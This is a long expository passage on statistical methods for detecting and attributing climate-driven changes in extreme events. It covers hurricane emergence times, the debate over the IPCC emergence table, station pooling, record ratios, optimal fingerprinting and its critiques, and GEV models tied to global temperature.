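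Simulations show the same contrast between heat and rain. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp, 2022) used large ensembles, which are sets of simulations with the same model and forcing but different starting conditions, to count days hotter or wetter than a level that a single day should exceed about once in ten years. It split the uncertainty in future counts between internal variability, differences among models and differences among emission scenarios. For heat, internal variability was the largest source for about two decades, after which the other two grew. For rain, it remained the largest throughout the century except in some tropical regions, so better climate models would do little to narrow rainfall projections outside those regions.

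They also found that internal variability, which is roughly constant for average temperatures, increased with the number of extremes. Poisson counts behave the same way, so a growing signal in a count comes with some extra noise.

### Hurricanes and the damage they do

In *Modeled Impact of Anthropogenic Warming on the Frequency of Intense Atlantic Hurricanes*, Bender, Knutson and colleagues (2010) estimated how long a projected increase in the strongest storms would take to emerge. They ran a regional model of the Atlantic hurricane seasons from 1980 to 2006, once under observed conditions and once with the average warming that 18 global models projected over 80 years added. This model could not produce the most intense hurricanes, so they reran each of its storms in two versions of a finer-resolution model that US forecasters use.

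The warmer climate had 28% fewer storms overall but 81% more in categories 4 and 5, the strongest two. Even the simulations produced few very strong storms. The number with winds above 60 metres per second rose from 24 to 46 in the warmer climate. When Bender and colleagues simulated the warming from each of four global models separately, the change in category 4 and 5 storms ranged from a 110% increase to a 53% decrease.

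To estimate the emergence time, they converted the 81% into a linear trend of 10.1% per decade. The Atlantic averaged 1.34 such storms a year from 1944 to 2008, so the trend adds 0.136 storms a year each decade. They then simulated future records by drawing years at random, with replacement, from those 65 years and adding the trend. They made 1,000 series for each record length and fitted a straight line to each series. They defined the emergence time as the length beyond which fewer than 5% of the lines slope downwards, and it came to about 60 years.

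The trend formula from Li and colleagues gives almost the same result, 62 years. With the 5% criterion its constant becomes 3.2, and if the counts are Poisson, their standard deviation is √1.34, or 1.16. As before, the power at 62 years is only about 50%, and reaching 80% takes about 80 years.

Other assumptions about the noise changed the 60-year estimate by only a decade or so. Using a higher recent baseline of 1.86 storms a year shortened it to 50 years, and removing slow swings from the record before resampling shortened it to 55. Resampling blocks of three or seven consecutive years, which keeps some of the clustering, lengthened it to 65 or 70. Bender and colleagues suspected that 60 years was a lower bound, because natural swings lasting several decades could hide the trend for longer. But warming before 2008 may have contributed part of the signal, which could make the calendar date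 a few decades earlier.

The size of the projected increase matters much more. Political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. points out in *It's Later Than You Think* (The Honest Broker, 2024) that the IPCC's 2021 assessment projects almost no change in the global number of category 4 and 5 storms at 2 °C of warming. The Atlantic could differ from the global average. But if its true trend were a quarter of the one Bender and colleagues used, emergence would take about 150 years according to the formula.

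Trends in losses take even longer to emerge. In 2011 Ryan Crompton, Pielke and John McAneney combined the storm frequencies from Bender and colleagues with 106 years of US hurricane losses, normalised for inflation and for growth in population and wealth. They built many artificial loss series and estimated how long a trend would take to emerge with 95% confidence. It took 260 years for the 18-model average and between 120 and 550 years across all the projections. The longest time came from a projection in which damage fell by only about a tenth.

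Part of the delay arises because damage is projected to increase less than the number of the strongest storms. Category 3 storms have caused 37% of US hurricane damage, and in the 18-model projection their number falls by 45%. Because of this and smaller offsets, an 81% increase in Category 4 and 5 storms raises damage by only about 28%. By the trend formula, this weaker trend alone lengthens the wait from 60 years to about 120. A wait of 260 years would also require annual losses to vary about three times as much, relative to their mean, as annual storm counts do. That is plausible because a single landfall can cause most of a decade's damage.

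Emanuel (2011), in *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*, objected that this design assumed landfalling storms change in the same proportion as storms in the whole Atlantic, although their tracks may shift, and that sorting storms into five categories misses any strengthening within a category. Emanuel instead simulated 5,000 US landfalls for each of four climate models in both the late twentieth-century and late twenty-first-century climates. He estimated damage by applying the simulated winds to a map of insured property. Damage rose with the cube of the wind speed in excess of 50 knots until it approached total loss.

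Emanuel used these storms to build 1,000 century-long damage series for each model. By the criterion used for the hurricane counts, the increase in damage emerged after 40, 113 and 170 years in three models. In the fourth, damage fell slightly and the change had not emerged after 200 years. Pielke takes these results as confirmation, while Emanuel describes the emergence times as somewhat shorter than those in the other study. Both descriptions are fair, since the two studies used different climate models and the change emerged within a century in only one of Emanuel's four.

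Emanuel's more important objection was to using emergence as a guide to policy. In the model with the 40-year emergence time, the probability distribution of accumulated damage was visibly different from that of an unchanged climate after 25 years. An insurer pricing risk over the next few decades would care about that difference. But the difference is visible across 1,000 simulated histories, and we can observe only one real history, so anyone acting on it has to trust the model before the losses can confirm it.

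Some researchers think they can already see a signal in the losses. The website Climate Signals summarises a statistical analysis that found an upward trend between 1900 and 2005 that the usual socioeconomic variables could not explain. The analysis attributed 2% to 12% of the normalised losses of 2005 to climate change. But Emanuel, citing earlier work by Pielke and others, saw little evidence of a trend in US damage. Such results depend heavily on the adjustment for a century of coastal building, because a small error in it can produce or remove a trend of this size.

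### The IPCC's table of emergence

The IPCC's 2021 chapter *Climate Change Information for Regional Impact and for Risk Assessment* summarises the emergence of many climate hazards, and includes a table with a row for each hazard. Coloured cells mark where there is at least medium confidence that a signal has already emerged, or will emerge by 2050 or 2100 under very high emissions, and the other cells are white.

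In *What the IPCC Actually Says About Extreme Weather*, Pielke emphasized the hazards in which no signal has emerged. By his reading, signals have emerged in extreme heat and cold spells, but not in river floods, heavy rain, landslides, any kind of drought, severe windstorms, tropical cyclones, hail or several other hazards. Among the hazards without a signal so far, only heavy rain and the flooding it causes should show one by 2100. Pielke accepted that a change can be happening undetected, but argued that a signal too small to detect cannot matter much in practice.

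The table became more contentious in July 2025, when a five-member working group cited it in a report released by the US Department of Energy. The group concluded that changes in most types of extreme weather cannot currently be attributed to human influence. In *Is this the most embarrassing error in the DOE Climate Working Group Report?*, Dessler replied that this confuses emergence with detection and attribution, neither of which requires a change to have emerged. Dessler and Kopp (2025) also organised a response from other scientists, *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*.

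Dessler first defined emergence as the point where the new average exceeds the largest pre-industrial value, and later corrected the threshold to a standard deviation. Pielke criticized the mistake in *Bunk from the Brink*. The IPCC's glossary describes emergence as a signal being "statistically detected", and its chapter allows two tests, one of which checks whether a distribution differs significantly from that of a reference period. Pielke concluded that, for the past, detection and emergence are conceptually the same.

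Pielke is right about the wording, but his conclusion does not follow. The IPCC based its statement about heat partly on King and colleagues, who compared 20-year windows with a baseline. That comparison is formally a significance test, but it gains no power as the record grows. A trend fitted to a century of data, or to many stations together, can be significant well before a 20-year window passes that test.

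Heavy rain is the clearest example. Its cell for the present is white, but Dessler quotes another chapter of the same assessment, which finds that human influence is likely the main cause of the observed intensification of heavy rain over land. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least two in three. Pielke considers the two chapters consistent and would amend the working group's sentence to say that changes in most types of extreme cannot be detected or attributed "with high confidence". The amended claim is easier to defend but much weaker than the original.

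The evidence for tropical cyclones is less clear. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Regional trends in extreme events in the IPCC 2021 report*, the share of cyclones in categories 3 to 5 has likely increased worldwide over four decades, by more than internal variability alone can explain, but there is low confidence in long-term trends in the total number of cyclones. A white cell for cyclones therefore covers several quantities, and the evidence of change is stronger for some than for others.

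Pielke's argument about practical significance fails for rare events. A doubling in the frequency of a once-a-century flood would matter greatly to dam designers, but they probably couldn't detect it from local flood counts for centuries. The 28% increase in hurricane damage in a study Pielke co-wrote would cost a lot of money during the 260 years before it emerged. The argument works better for quantities that researchers can measure precisely every year, because a large change in them would be hard to miss.

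The less power a test has, the less its failure to detect a change should reassure anyone. Suppose someone initially thinks the flood's frequency is equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same, and then a 50-year count shows no significant increase. That result has a 92% chance if the frequency has doubled and a 99% chance if it has stayed the same, so the probability of a doubling falls only from 50% to 48%. If a 906-year count showed no significant increase, the probability would fall to about 17%.

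A white cell can also reflect sparse data, as the climate scientist Tim Osborn points out in an explanation reproduced in *Emergence of Climate Impact Factors in IPCC Assessments* (2024). He adds that the table covers changes relative to local variability. A trend too weak to stand out at any one place can emerge for a whole region if many places share it.

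## Gaining power by using many places at once

It would take about 900 years of records from a single rain gauge to show that a once-a-century downpour had doubled in frequency. But thousands of gauges around the world have each run for half a century or more, and climate scientists use their combined records in two ways. Pooling lets many sites substitute for many years, while fingerprinting searches the combined data for the pattern of change that a particular cause should produce.

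### Places in exchange for years

In the best case, a year of data from another site adds as much information as another year from the same site. If the risk had doubled at 100 gauges with independent weather, nine years of data from all of them would be as informative as 900 years from one. This assumes that the sites changed in roughly the same way. If the risk rose at half of the gauges and fell at the other half, the total number of floods might not change. Pooled data also can't show whether flood risk has doubled in a particular town.

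Researchers usually also study the wettest day of each year instead of once-a-century downpours, so that each gauge supplies a useful value every year. For rain, this may even be better than studying the average. In *Detectability of Anthropogenic Changes in Annual Temperature and Precipitation Extremes* (2004), Hegerl, Zwiers and colleagues searched two climate models for measures that would reveal human influence early. Rain on the wettest day of the year increased over land by 4.1% in one model and 8.8% in the other, while total annual rainfall increased by less than 1% in both.

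However, the rarest downpours may change at a different rate from the wettest day of the year. Fischer's 2015 slides, *A plethora of noise*, showed that in climate models, the rarer the heavy rain, the more its frequency increases with warming. If the models are right, a trend in annual maxima understates the change in the rarest downpours, but gauges have recorded too few of them to check this.

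### How many independent places there are

Neighbouring gauges often catch the same storm, so they do not provide separate evidence. Suppose that n stations all have noise with variance σ² and that the noise at any two of them has correlation r. The variance of their average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the stations were independent, it would be σ²/n. The correlated stations are therefore worth only

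n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, a number known as the effective sample size. With a correlation of just 0.05, which would be hard to notice between any two stations, 1,000 stations count as about 20. The last column of the table divides the 900 years for a single gauge by the effective number.

| Average correlation between stations | Effective number for 1,000 stations | Effective number for 10,000 stations | Years for 1,000 stations to detect a doubled 100-year event |
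|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 909 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 99 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 46 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 180 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so once there are many stations, adding more with the same correlation is almost useless. Adding stations on another continent helps more because it lowers the average correlation. For the last column, the relevant correlation is between occurrences of the rare event, which is usually weaker than the correlation between ordinary rainfall amounts. Heatwaves cover much larger areas than cloudbursts, so a given region contains fewer independent samples of heat than of heavy rain, although the heat signal is stronger.

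The simplest form of pooling is a regional average. Fischer's slides show that, in one climate model, the frequency of heavy-rain days changes erratically at a single grid point but rises smoothly when averaged over northern Europe. *Robust spatially aggregated projections of climate extremes* (Fischer, Beyerle and Knutti, 2014) compared 21 runs of a model that differed only in their starting conditions. Local changes in extremes varied widely between the runs, but changes aggregated over land were consistent.

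Noise can make two models seem to disagree when they don't. Fischer compared two models' maps of how the wettest day of the year had changed over the observed period, and the correlation between the maps was only 0.04. The correlation between the models' forced signals was 0.59, and their average increases were close, at 3.4% and 3.8% per degree of global warming. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from internal variability.

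### Counting significant trends

Another way to pool stations is to test each one separately and count the significant results. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, about 2.5% of stations with no real trend will show a significant increase and another 2.5% a significant decrease. A much higher percentage of increases is evidence of a general change, even if it isn't clear which increases are real.

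Westra, Alexander and Zwiers (2013), in *Global Increasing Trends in Annual Maximum Daily Precipitation*, looked for trends in precipitation on the wettest day of each year at 8,326 stations with more than 30 years of data between 1900 and 2009. The median record was 53 years long. At each station they applied the Mann–Kendall test, which takes every pair of years and counts how often the later year had the higher value and how often the earlier one did. If there is no trend, the two counts should be similar. The test only compares which value is higher, so it works for any shape of distribution.

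The wettest day had become significantly wetter at 8.6% of stations and significantly drier at 2.0%. About 720 stations had significant increases, whereas chance alone would produce about 210, or 2.5%. The strength of this evidence depends on how correlated the stations' results are. If the stations were independent, chance would rarely move the expected 210 by more than 30. But if the test results at any two stations had a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the percentage would be 3.5 points, and 8.6% would be less than two standard deviations above 2.5%.

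Westra and colleagues did not need to estimate that correlation. They arranged the data in a table with a row for each year and a column for each station, then made 1,000 artificial records by drawing whole rows at random, with replacement. Each row keeps the same year's weather at all stations together, so the artificial records have the same links between places as the real one, but the random order of the years removes any trend. The observed 8.6% lay clearly outside the range of the artificial records, while the 2.0% lay inside it. Some rise, significant or not, appeared at 64% of stations, which was also clearly outside the range expected by chance.

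Any single gauge still provides very weak evidence. All three percentages fit a bell curve of trend estimates centred only about 0.4 standard errors above zero and about 14% wider than chance alone would make it. A station with a true trend of about 0.4 standard errors has only about a 6% chance of showing a significant increase. The extra width may come from real differences in how local rain responds to warming, or from changes in instruments and stations.

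Westra and colleagues also estimated that, at the median station, the rain on the wettest day increased by 5.9% to 7.7% per degree of global warming, depending on the period and the minimum record length. Weighting the stations by area gave 7.0%, close to the increase of about 7% per degree in the water vapour that air can hold. The same researchers and others later repeated the analysis with data up to 2018 and found a similar median increase, 6.6%, and a larger share of stations with significant increases.

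However, the global median does not show how much the increase varied by latitude. The estimated increase did not differ significantly from zero around 13° south and 11° north. It was largest near the equator, but only 59 stations there had long enough records, while the best-covered northern latitudes had almost a hundred times as many.

Researchers can also pool the trends without testing each one. In *Detection of spatially aggregated changes in temperature and precipitation extremes*, Fischer and Knutti (2014) compared the distribution of local trends across the globe from 1960 to 2010 with the distribution that internal variability alone would produce. Many of the local trends were not significant, but the whole distribution had clearly shifted towards heavier rain and hotter extremes. Climate models reproduced the general shift, though they tended to underestimate how much heavy rain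 intensified and overestimate how much heat did.

Fischer and Knutti also used simulations that differed only in their starting conditions, and found that internal variability can hide or amplify a region's forced trend for many decades. The heaviest rain can therefore weaken in one region for 50 years while it intensifies globally, but this also makes the pooled result poor evidence about that region's future. Fischer's slides give a model-based global estimate that 18% of heavy-rain days over land (range 10% to 28%) were attributable to the first 0.85 °C of warming. This is a probability ratio of about 1.2, which would be very hard to detect at a single station.

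### Counting records

Records are also useful for pooling, because their expected number in an unchanging climate follows from a very simple argument. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, explain it in a review. If n years are independent and all come from the same distribution, each year is equally likely to have been the hottest. The chance that the latest year sets a record is therefore 1/n. A station should set a record with probability 1/2 in its second year, 1/3 in its third year and 1/100 in its hundredth. Adding these chances, and counting the first year as a record, gives

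1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

records in a century. The expected number rises to only 7.5 in 1,000 years and 9.8 in 10,000.

The argument works for any continuous distribution, including heavy-tailed ones, so it doesn't require an estimate of the shape parameter. Five records a century at one station are too few to reveal a trend, but records from thousands of stations can reveal one. Among 1,000 independent stations in their hundredth year, about 10 should set a record if the climate isn't changing. If temperature follows a bell curve and has risen steadily by 0.02 standard deviations a year, each station has about a 4.5% chance of setting a record, so about 45 should do so. Correlation between stations reduces the power of this comparison, as it does for trends.

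The 1/n rule also assumes that years are independent. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen offered a bet that one of the next three years would be the hottest in a century. According to Fischer, Bador and colleagues, the chance of this was around 5% in an unchanging climate with independent years, but could have been as high as 75% given the warming and the tendency of warm years to follow each other. Global temperature set a new record in 1990.

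Researchers summarise changes in records as a record ratio, the observed number of records divided by the number expected in an unchanging climate. *Record-breaking heavy rainfall events increased under global warming* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2015) used data from thousands of stations, covering 1901 to 2010, and reported a ratio of 1.12 for daily rainfall from 1980 to 2010. South East Asia had 56% more records than expected and Europe had 31% more, but the Mediterranean region had 27% fewer and the western United States had 21% fewer.

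By 2010 the long-term trend had raised the global excess to 26%. The institute quotes one of the scientists as saying that only long-term warming could explain one in four of that year's records. The share is actually about one in five, because a 26% excess means 26 extra records in every 126. The excess has since grown. Fischer, Bador and colleagues, using different data, report over 40% more daily rainfall records than expected. On land, they found about 4.1 times as many all-time daily heat records in 2016–2024 as an unchanging climate would produce, and only about half as many cold records.

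The record ratio depends on how fast the climate is changing as well as how far it has changed, because each new record sets a higher threshold for the next. In the climate models that Fischer, Bador and colleagues reviewed, the ratio for heat reaches about 16 by the end of the century under high emissions. Under low emissions it falls to about 2.9, below its current value, because temperatures rise more slowly. A falling ratio therefore does not mean that the danger from heat has fallen.

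The margin by which each record beats the last is harder to interpret. Fischer and colleagues show that in an unchanging climate, these margins tend to shrink if the distribution's tail is bounded, stay about the same if it is exponential, and grow if it is heavy. A heavy tail would therefore produce disasters that break the previous record by more and more, even if the risk had stayed the same.

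### Searching for a predicted pattern

Counting trends or records can establish that more has changed than chance would explain, but it uses little information about what caused the change. Fingerprinting adds a prediction of where and when the change should appear. The usual form is a regression,

y = Xb + e.

Here y is a list of observed changes, such as temperature trends in many regions or rainfall in successive five-year periods. Each column of X is the fingerprint of one forcing or group of forcings, which is the list of corresponding changes in climate models under that forcing or group. The scaling factor b is the number by which the fingerprint must be multiplied to match the observations, and e is internal variability.

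An ordinary regression would treat every entry in y as equally reliable. The method that Hasselmann developed gives less weight to combinations of entries that fluctuate strongly without any forcing. If C is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together, the estimate is

b̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. Under the method's assumptions, this estimate has the smallest variance of any unbiased linear one, which is why researchers call the method optimal fingerprinting.

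Data from a second region can make a signal easier to detect even if the forcing doesn't affect that region. Suppose a forcing warms region A by one degree and leaves region B unchanged, and that noise in each region has a standard deviation of one degree. Region A alone has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. If the noise in the two regions has a correlation of 0.8, much of the noise in A can be estimated from B. Subtracting 0.8 times B's temperature from A's leaves the signal intact but cuts the standard deviation of the noise to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6 degrees, which raises the ratio to 1.67. If the forcing instead warms both regions by one degree, the correlation lowers the best possible ratio from 1.41 to 1.05. Correlated noise therefore makes detection hardest when it has the same pattern as the signal.

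If the confidence interval around b̂ lies entirely above 0, researchers have detected the fingerprint. If it also includes 1, the observed change is consistent in size with the models' prediction. An interval from 0.4 to 1.8 would meet both conditions, while one from 1.3 to 2.5 would mean that the models had the right pattern but underestimated its strength. Smith adds that a claim about human influence requires the coefficient for human forcing to be significant when the regression includes all the natural forcings. Researchers can separate the forcings only if their fingerprints differ enough. If two forcings produced the same pattern, no amount of data could determine how much each had contributed.

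### The fingerprint in extreme rain

*Human contribution to more-intense precipitation extremes* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) was the first formal attribution of heavier extreme rain to human influence. The study used the rainfall on the wettest day and in the wettest five-day period of each year from 1951 to 1999, taken from a gridded data set built on 6,000 stations. It covered only Northern Hemisphere land because it required more than 40 years of data at each grid point.

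A wet day in India brings far more rain than one in Siberia, so averaging millimetres would have let the wettest regions dominate. Min and colleagues therefore fitted a GEV distribution to the annual maxima at each grid point and replaced each maximum with its percentile in that distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did the same with the models' rainfall. They then averaged the values over large regions and over five-year periods, except for the first period, which was four years. This reduced the observations for the hemisphere to ten numbers.

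The main fingerprint was the average of 19 runs from six climate models with human forcings alone. A second came from 16 runs of five models that also included volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. The noise estimate came from the models' control simulations, divided into 106 separate 49-year segments, each as long as the observed record.

A covariance matrix for ten numbers contains 55 different variances and covariances, which can be estimated only roughly from 106 segments. Min and colleagues therefore ran the regression on just the four patterns of variation (called empirical orthogonal functions) that accounted for most of the noise variance, between 52% and 63%.

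The confidence interval for human forcing lay above 0 for both measures of extreme rain, so the fingerprint was detectable. It generally stayed above 0 when Min and colleagues doubled their estimate of internal variability. The best estimates of b were above 1, and no individual simulation had a trend as strong as the observed one. The models may therefore have underestimated the increase, although few stations and poorly simulated rainfall could also have contributed to the gap.

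Detection failed for areas smaller than a continent. It was also less robust when the fingerprint included natural forcings (volcanoes and the sun), even though these did influence the real climate. Min and colleagues explain that natural forcings alone would have caused cooling and drying over those decades, so including them made the simulated signal smaller and harder to separate from noise. That cooling and drying also makes natural forcings an unlikely explanation for the observed increase.

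### If the noise estimate is wrong

The regression can give unjustifiably high confidence if the models underestimate internal variability. Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, warned that climate models are likely to have too little variability at small scales. Optimal fingerprinting makes this worse because it gives the most weight to whatever appears least noisy. If the standard deviation of the models' noise is half the true value, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 33%.

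Allen and Tett proposed using only the patterns of variation for which the models' variability seems adequate. They also introduced the residual consistency test, which compares the variation that the regression leaves unexplained with the models' noise. If the unexplained variation is too large, the models probably vary too little. In the study of extreme rain, a few of the regressions passed this test only after Min and colleagues doubled the noise.

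In 2021 the economist Ross McKitrick argued that the statistical basis of the method was faulty. Allen and Tett had relied on the Gauss–Markov theorem, which gives conditions under which a regression is unbiased and as precise as possible. McKitrick pointed out that they had omitted the condition that the errors must average zero whatever the values in X. This condition fails if the models leave out a slow natural influence whose pattern resembles the human one, and the regression then attributes that influence's effect to human forcing. McKitrick also objected that C comes from a climate model and can't be inverted without discarding most of its patterns, and that Allen and Tett had never stated exactly what their consistency test tested. He added that the noise estimate comes from models that already assume greenhouse gases have a large effect.

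Statisticians who reviewed the method in response concluded that it survives much of this criticism if the control simulations are independent of the observations and provide an estimate of the noise covariance that converges on the true one. If only the second condition fails, b̂ is still unbiased and converges on the right value under routine assumptions, but it is no longer the most precise estimate. The width of the confidence interval, however, depends directly on the noise estimate.

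McKitrick's point about omitted influences is the strongest, because a longer record would not remove the bias. The objection that models assume the answer is weaker, because greenhouse gases stay constant in a control simulation, and the strength of a model's response to them therefore affects its internal variability only indirectly. Researchers can also compare that variability with the real climate's, as Min and colleagues did.

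Other statisticians checked for spurious regression, in which two series appear related only because both have a trend. They compared observed global mean temperatures with 13 climate models and found no evidence of it, but their result does not cover rainfall extremes.

McKitrick raised a further objection in 2022 to total least squares, the type of regression that Min and colleagues used. A fingerprint averaged over a few model runs still contains some noise, which biases the estimate from an ordinary regression towards 0. Total least squares corrects for this, but McKitrick showed that it is unreliable if there is no real signal. A detection is therefore more convincing if it also holds in an ordinary regression, where the bias makes a signal harder to detect.

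For global temperature, a direct way to address the main concern is to ask how much internal variability would be needed to explain the warming. Sippel (2021) compared the observed trend with the variability in many models. In some models, the chance of such a trend arising internally was extremely small. In the most variable, the trend was only about twice the standard deviation, which made a large natural contribution highly unlikely but not quite implausible. Sippel's team then built a fingerprint designed to be insensitive to slow internal swings. They estimated that forcing had caused about 0.8 °C of warming over 40 years, and the detection held even when they doubled the decade-to-decade variability.

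### Fingerprints learned from simulations

That fingerprint came from machine learning. Researchers can train a statistical model on climate simulations to find the pattern that best indicates how warm the planet is, instead of starting with a pattern and measuring its strength. In 2020 Sebastian Sippel and colleagues used this approach to detect climate change in the global weather of a single day.

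*ClimDetect* (Yu, Hinck and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in three steps. First, researchers use a large set of simulations to fit a regression that predicts the year's global mean temperature from a map of one day's temperature and humidity. The regression is regularised, which keeps its weights small so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in the simulations. Next, they apply it to days from 1850 to 1950 to find the range of predictions before most of the warming. Finally, they apply it to a map of a recent day. If the prediction lies outside the earlier range, they have detected a change.

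Every day since early 2012 has passed this test. A single day is enough because its map covers thousands of places, although their weather is far from independent. Detection still worked when the team subtracted the day's global average temperature, so it did not depend only on the whole map being warmer. The test does not show whether warming caused a particular storm or heatwave on that day.

Other researchers have used more flexible models. According to Yu and colleagues, Elizabeth Barnes and co-authors trained a neural network to predict the year from a map of annual temperature or rainfall. Another group trained one to estimate global temperature from daily rainfall alone, which has a much weaker signal. To make such methods easier to compare, Yu and colleagues assembled about 1.17 million simulated daily maps of temperature, humidity and rainfall. The training and test maps come from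 different climate models, so a method has to detect climate change in simulations from a model it wasn't trained on. Whether it works on real weather still depends on how well the simulations resemble the real climate.

Researchers using a learned fingerprint can also mistake one forcing for another, which is a form of the omitted-influence problem. In *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy in a climate model. They trained a regression to estimate the warming effect of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, from maps of annual temperature. The sun's brightness varied by up to 6 W/m² in the training data and by 25 W/m² in either direction in the most demanding test.

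With a standard regression, the typical error was 0.33 W/m² when the sun was normal but 1.32 W/m² under the large changes, because the regression wrongly attributed much of the sun's warming to carbon dioxide. Székely and colleagues then used anchor regression, which penalizes any part of the prediction error that a chosen variable, here the sun's brightness, can explain. The error fell to 0.62 W/m² under the large changes but rose slightly to 0.42 W/m² when the sun was normal. It rose because the method gave up some informative patterns that the sun also affected.

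This protects against an influence that is stronger than expected. But the researchers have to know which influence to guard against, so there is no such guarantee against a cause nobody has thought of. The influence also has to vary at least a little in the training data.

### Separate samples and advance predictions

Both techniques gain power from assumptions about how places are related. Pooling needs replicates that are at least partly independent. Researchers can often estimate the dependence by resampling whole years, as Westra and colleagues did, but this is harder when a disturbance affects every place at once and occurs only a few times in the record. Pooling AI incidents would have a similar problem if many of them involved the same few models.

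Fingerprinting needs a pattern that comes from outside the data being tested. A researcher who looked at the observations first could always find a pattern that matched them. Even testing 20 unrelated patterns at the 5% level would produce at least one false detection about 64% of the time. For heavy rain, theory and climate models predicted the intensification decades before it began to emerge in the records of many regions, as Fischer and Knutti point out in *Observed heavy precipitation increase confirms theory and early models*.

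## Tying extreme-value models to global temperature

Pooling and fingerprinting work best for continents or the whole globe. But after a heatwave or flood, people usually want to know how much more likely it had become where it happened. Researchers can estimate this from local observations if they assume that the distribution of annual extremes has shifted with global temperature. They can then use every year in the record to estimate the shift, including years without a remarkable event. The Heathrow figures came from a model of this kind.

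### A distribution that moves

Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, describe the version that World Weather Attribution, a group known for rapid studies of extreme events, uses as one step of its procedure. For heat, they assume that each year's maximum follows a GEV distribution with a constant scale σ and shape ξ, and a location of

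μ = μ₀ + αT.

Here T is the global mean temperature, smoothed over four years. It is a covariate, meaning a quantity on which the distribution's parameters depend. The slope α is how many degrees local extremes warm for each degree of global warming. Researchers estimate μ₀, α, σ and ξ together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed maxima most probable.

They then evaluate the fitted distribution at two global temperatures, today's (T₁) and that of the late nineteenth century (T₀). If the event reached a level y, its probability today is

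p₁ = 1 − exp{ −[1 + ξ(y − μ₀ − αT₁)/σ]^(−1/ξ) },

and the same formula with T₀ gives p₀, and hence the probability ratio. The fit also shows how much hotter an equally rare event has become. This change in intensity is simply

ΔI = α(T₁ − T₀).

For rain, a fixed shift in millimetres could produce negative rainfall, and warmer air tends to increase rain by a percentage. Philip and colleagues therefore let the location and scale grow by the same factor:

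μ = μ₀ exp(αT/μ₀) and σ = σ₀ exp(αT/μ₀).

Rainfall of every rarity then increases by the same percentage, 100 × [exp(α(T₁ − T₀)/μ₀) − 1].

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They resample the years, as Westra and colleagues did, but keep each year's maximum paired with that year's global temperature, which preserves the trend. They then refit the model and recalculate the ratio, and repeat the whole process about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting ratios is the confidence interval. If it excludes 1, the change is statistically significant.

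Philip and colleagues give the example of the storm that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016. An earlier study had fitted the rain model to three-day rainfall at 19 stations on the central US Gulf Coast, each with at least 80 years of data. The researchers resampled correlated stations together, and the 19 were equivalent to about eight independent ones. The fit gave a return period of about 500 years and a probability ratio of 2.8 (interval 1.7 to 3.8). Eight independent stations with 80 years of data each should record only one or two 500-year storms, which is too few to estimate the probability ratio by counting.

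The same fit implied that such storms had become 17% wetter since 1900 (interval 10% to 21%). The planet had warmed by about 1 °C, which would let air hold only about 7% more water vapour. Either something besides the extra vapour contributed, or natural variability exaggerated the trend.

The ratio can also be below 1. For a cold spell in Peru in 2013, researchers estimated a ratio of 0.08, so such cold would have been about 12 times as likely in the climate of 1880. They used a bell curve instead of a GEV distribution because they measured the cold spell as a three-month average and it was not very rare.

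### Why global temperature works better than the date

With global temperature as the covariate, the fitted location changes faster when the planet warms faster. A simpler model would let the location rise by a fixed amount each year, but the planet has not warmed at a steady rate. A straight line from 1900 to 2020 puts half the change before 1960, although well under half of the warming had happened by then. The simpler model's estimated trend would also depend more on the year in which the record begins.

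A temperature covariate also lets researchers estimate the pre-industrial probability from a record that starts in 1950. They only have to assume that the fitted relationship still holds a few tenths of a degree below the coolest years in the record. Using carbon dioxide concentration instead would give almost the same results, since its correlation with smoothed global temperature is 0.93.

The smoothing is meant to reduce the influence of El Niño, which warms the planet for a year or so and also changes the weather in many regions. Without smoothing, the fitted effect of global warming could include local effects of El Niño.

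The extra power comes mainly from assuming that moderate extremes change in the same way as the rare one under study. The model also assumes that nothing else with a similar trend affected the local extremes. Philip and colleagues note that in India, air pollution and irrigation have affected heat as much as global warming has. A significant α therefore amounts only to detection, so they use climate models for attribution.

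### How the shape parameter changes the answer

In a hypothetical town, the distribution of the year's hottest day has a scale parameter of 1.5 °C and shifts up by 1.5 °C for each degree of global warming. After 1.3 °C of global warming, the distribution has shifted by 1.95 °C, or 1.3 times the scale parameter. The table shows the probability ratio for events that now have a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10 chance each year.

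| Shape ξ | Ratio for an event that is now 1 in 100 | Its return period before warming | Ratio for an event that is now 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 370 years | 3.5 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 1,000 years | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | about 200 | 20,000 years | 13 |
| −0.3 | infinite | could not happen | 120 |

In the last row, today's 1 in 100 event is 3.7 °C above the current location parameter, or 5.7 °C above the old one. With a shape of −0.3, the old ceiling is σ/0.3, or 5 °C, above the old location parameter. The event is 0.7 °C above that ceiling, so p₀ is zero. In this example the ratio becomes infinite once the shape falls below about −0.25.

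Local records rarely determine the shape parameter ξ precisely enough to choose between these rows. In two fits to about 70 years of annual maxima, Smith found standard errors of 0.055 and 0.085 for ξ. With an error of that size, an estimate of −0.2 is compatible with both a ratio of about 10 and an infinite one.

The change in intensity is 1.95 °C in every row because it depends only on α and the amount of global warming. For very rare heat, it is therefore much safer to report than the ratio. Ratios for more common events are less sensitive to the shape parameter, as the last column shows.

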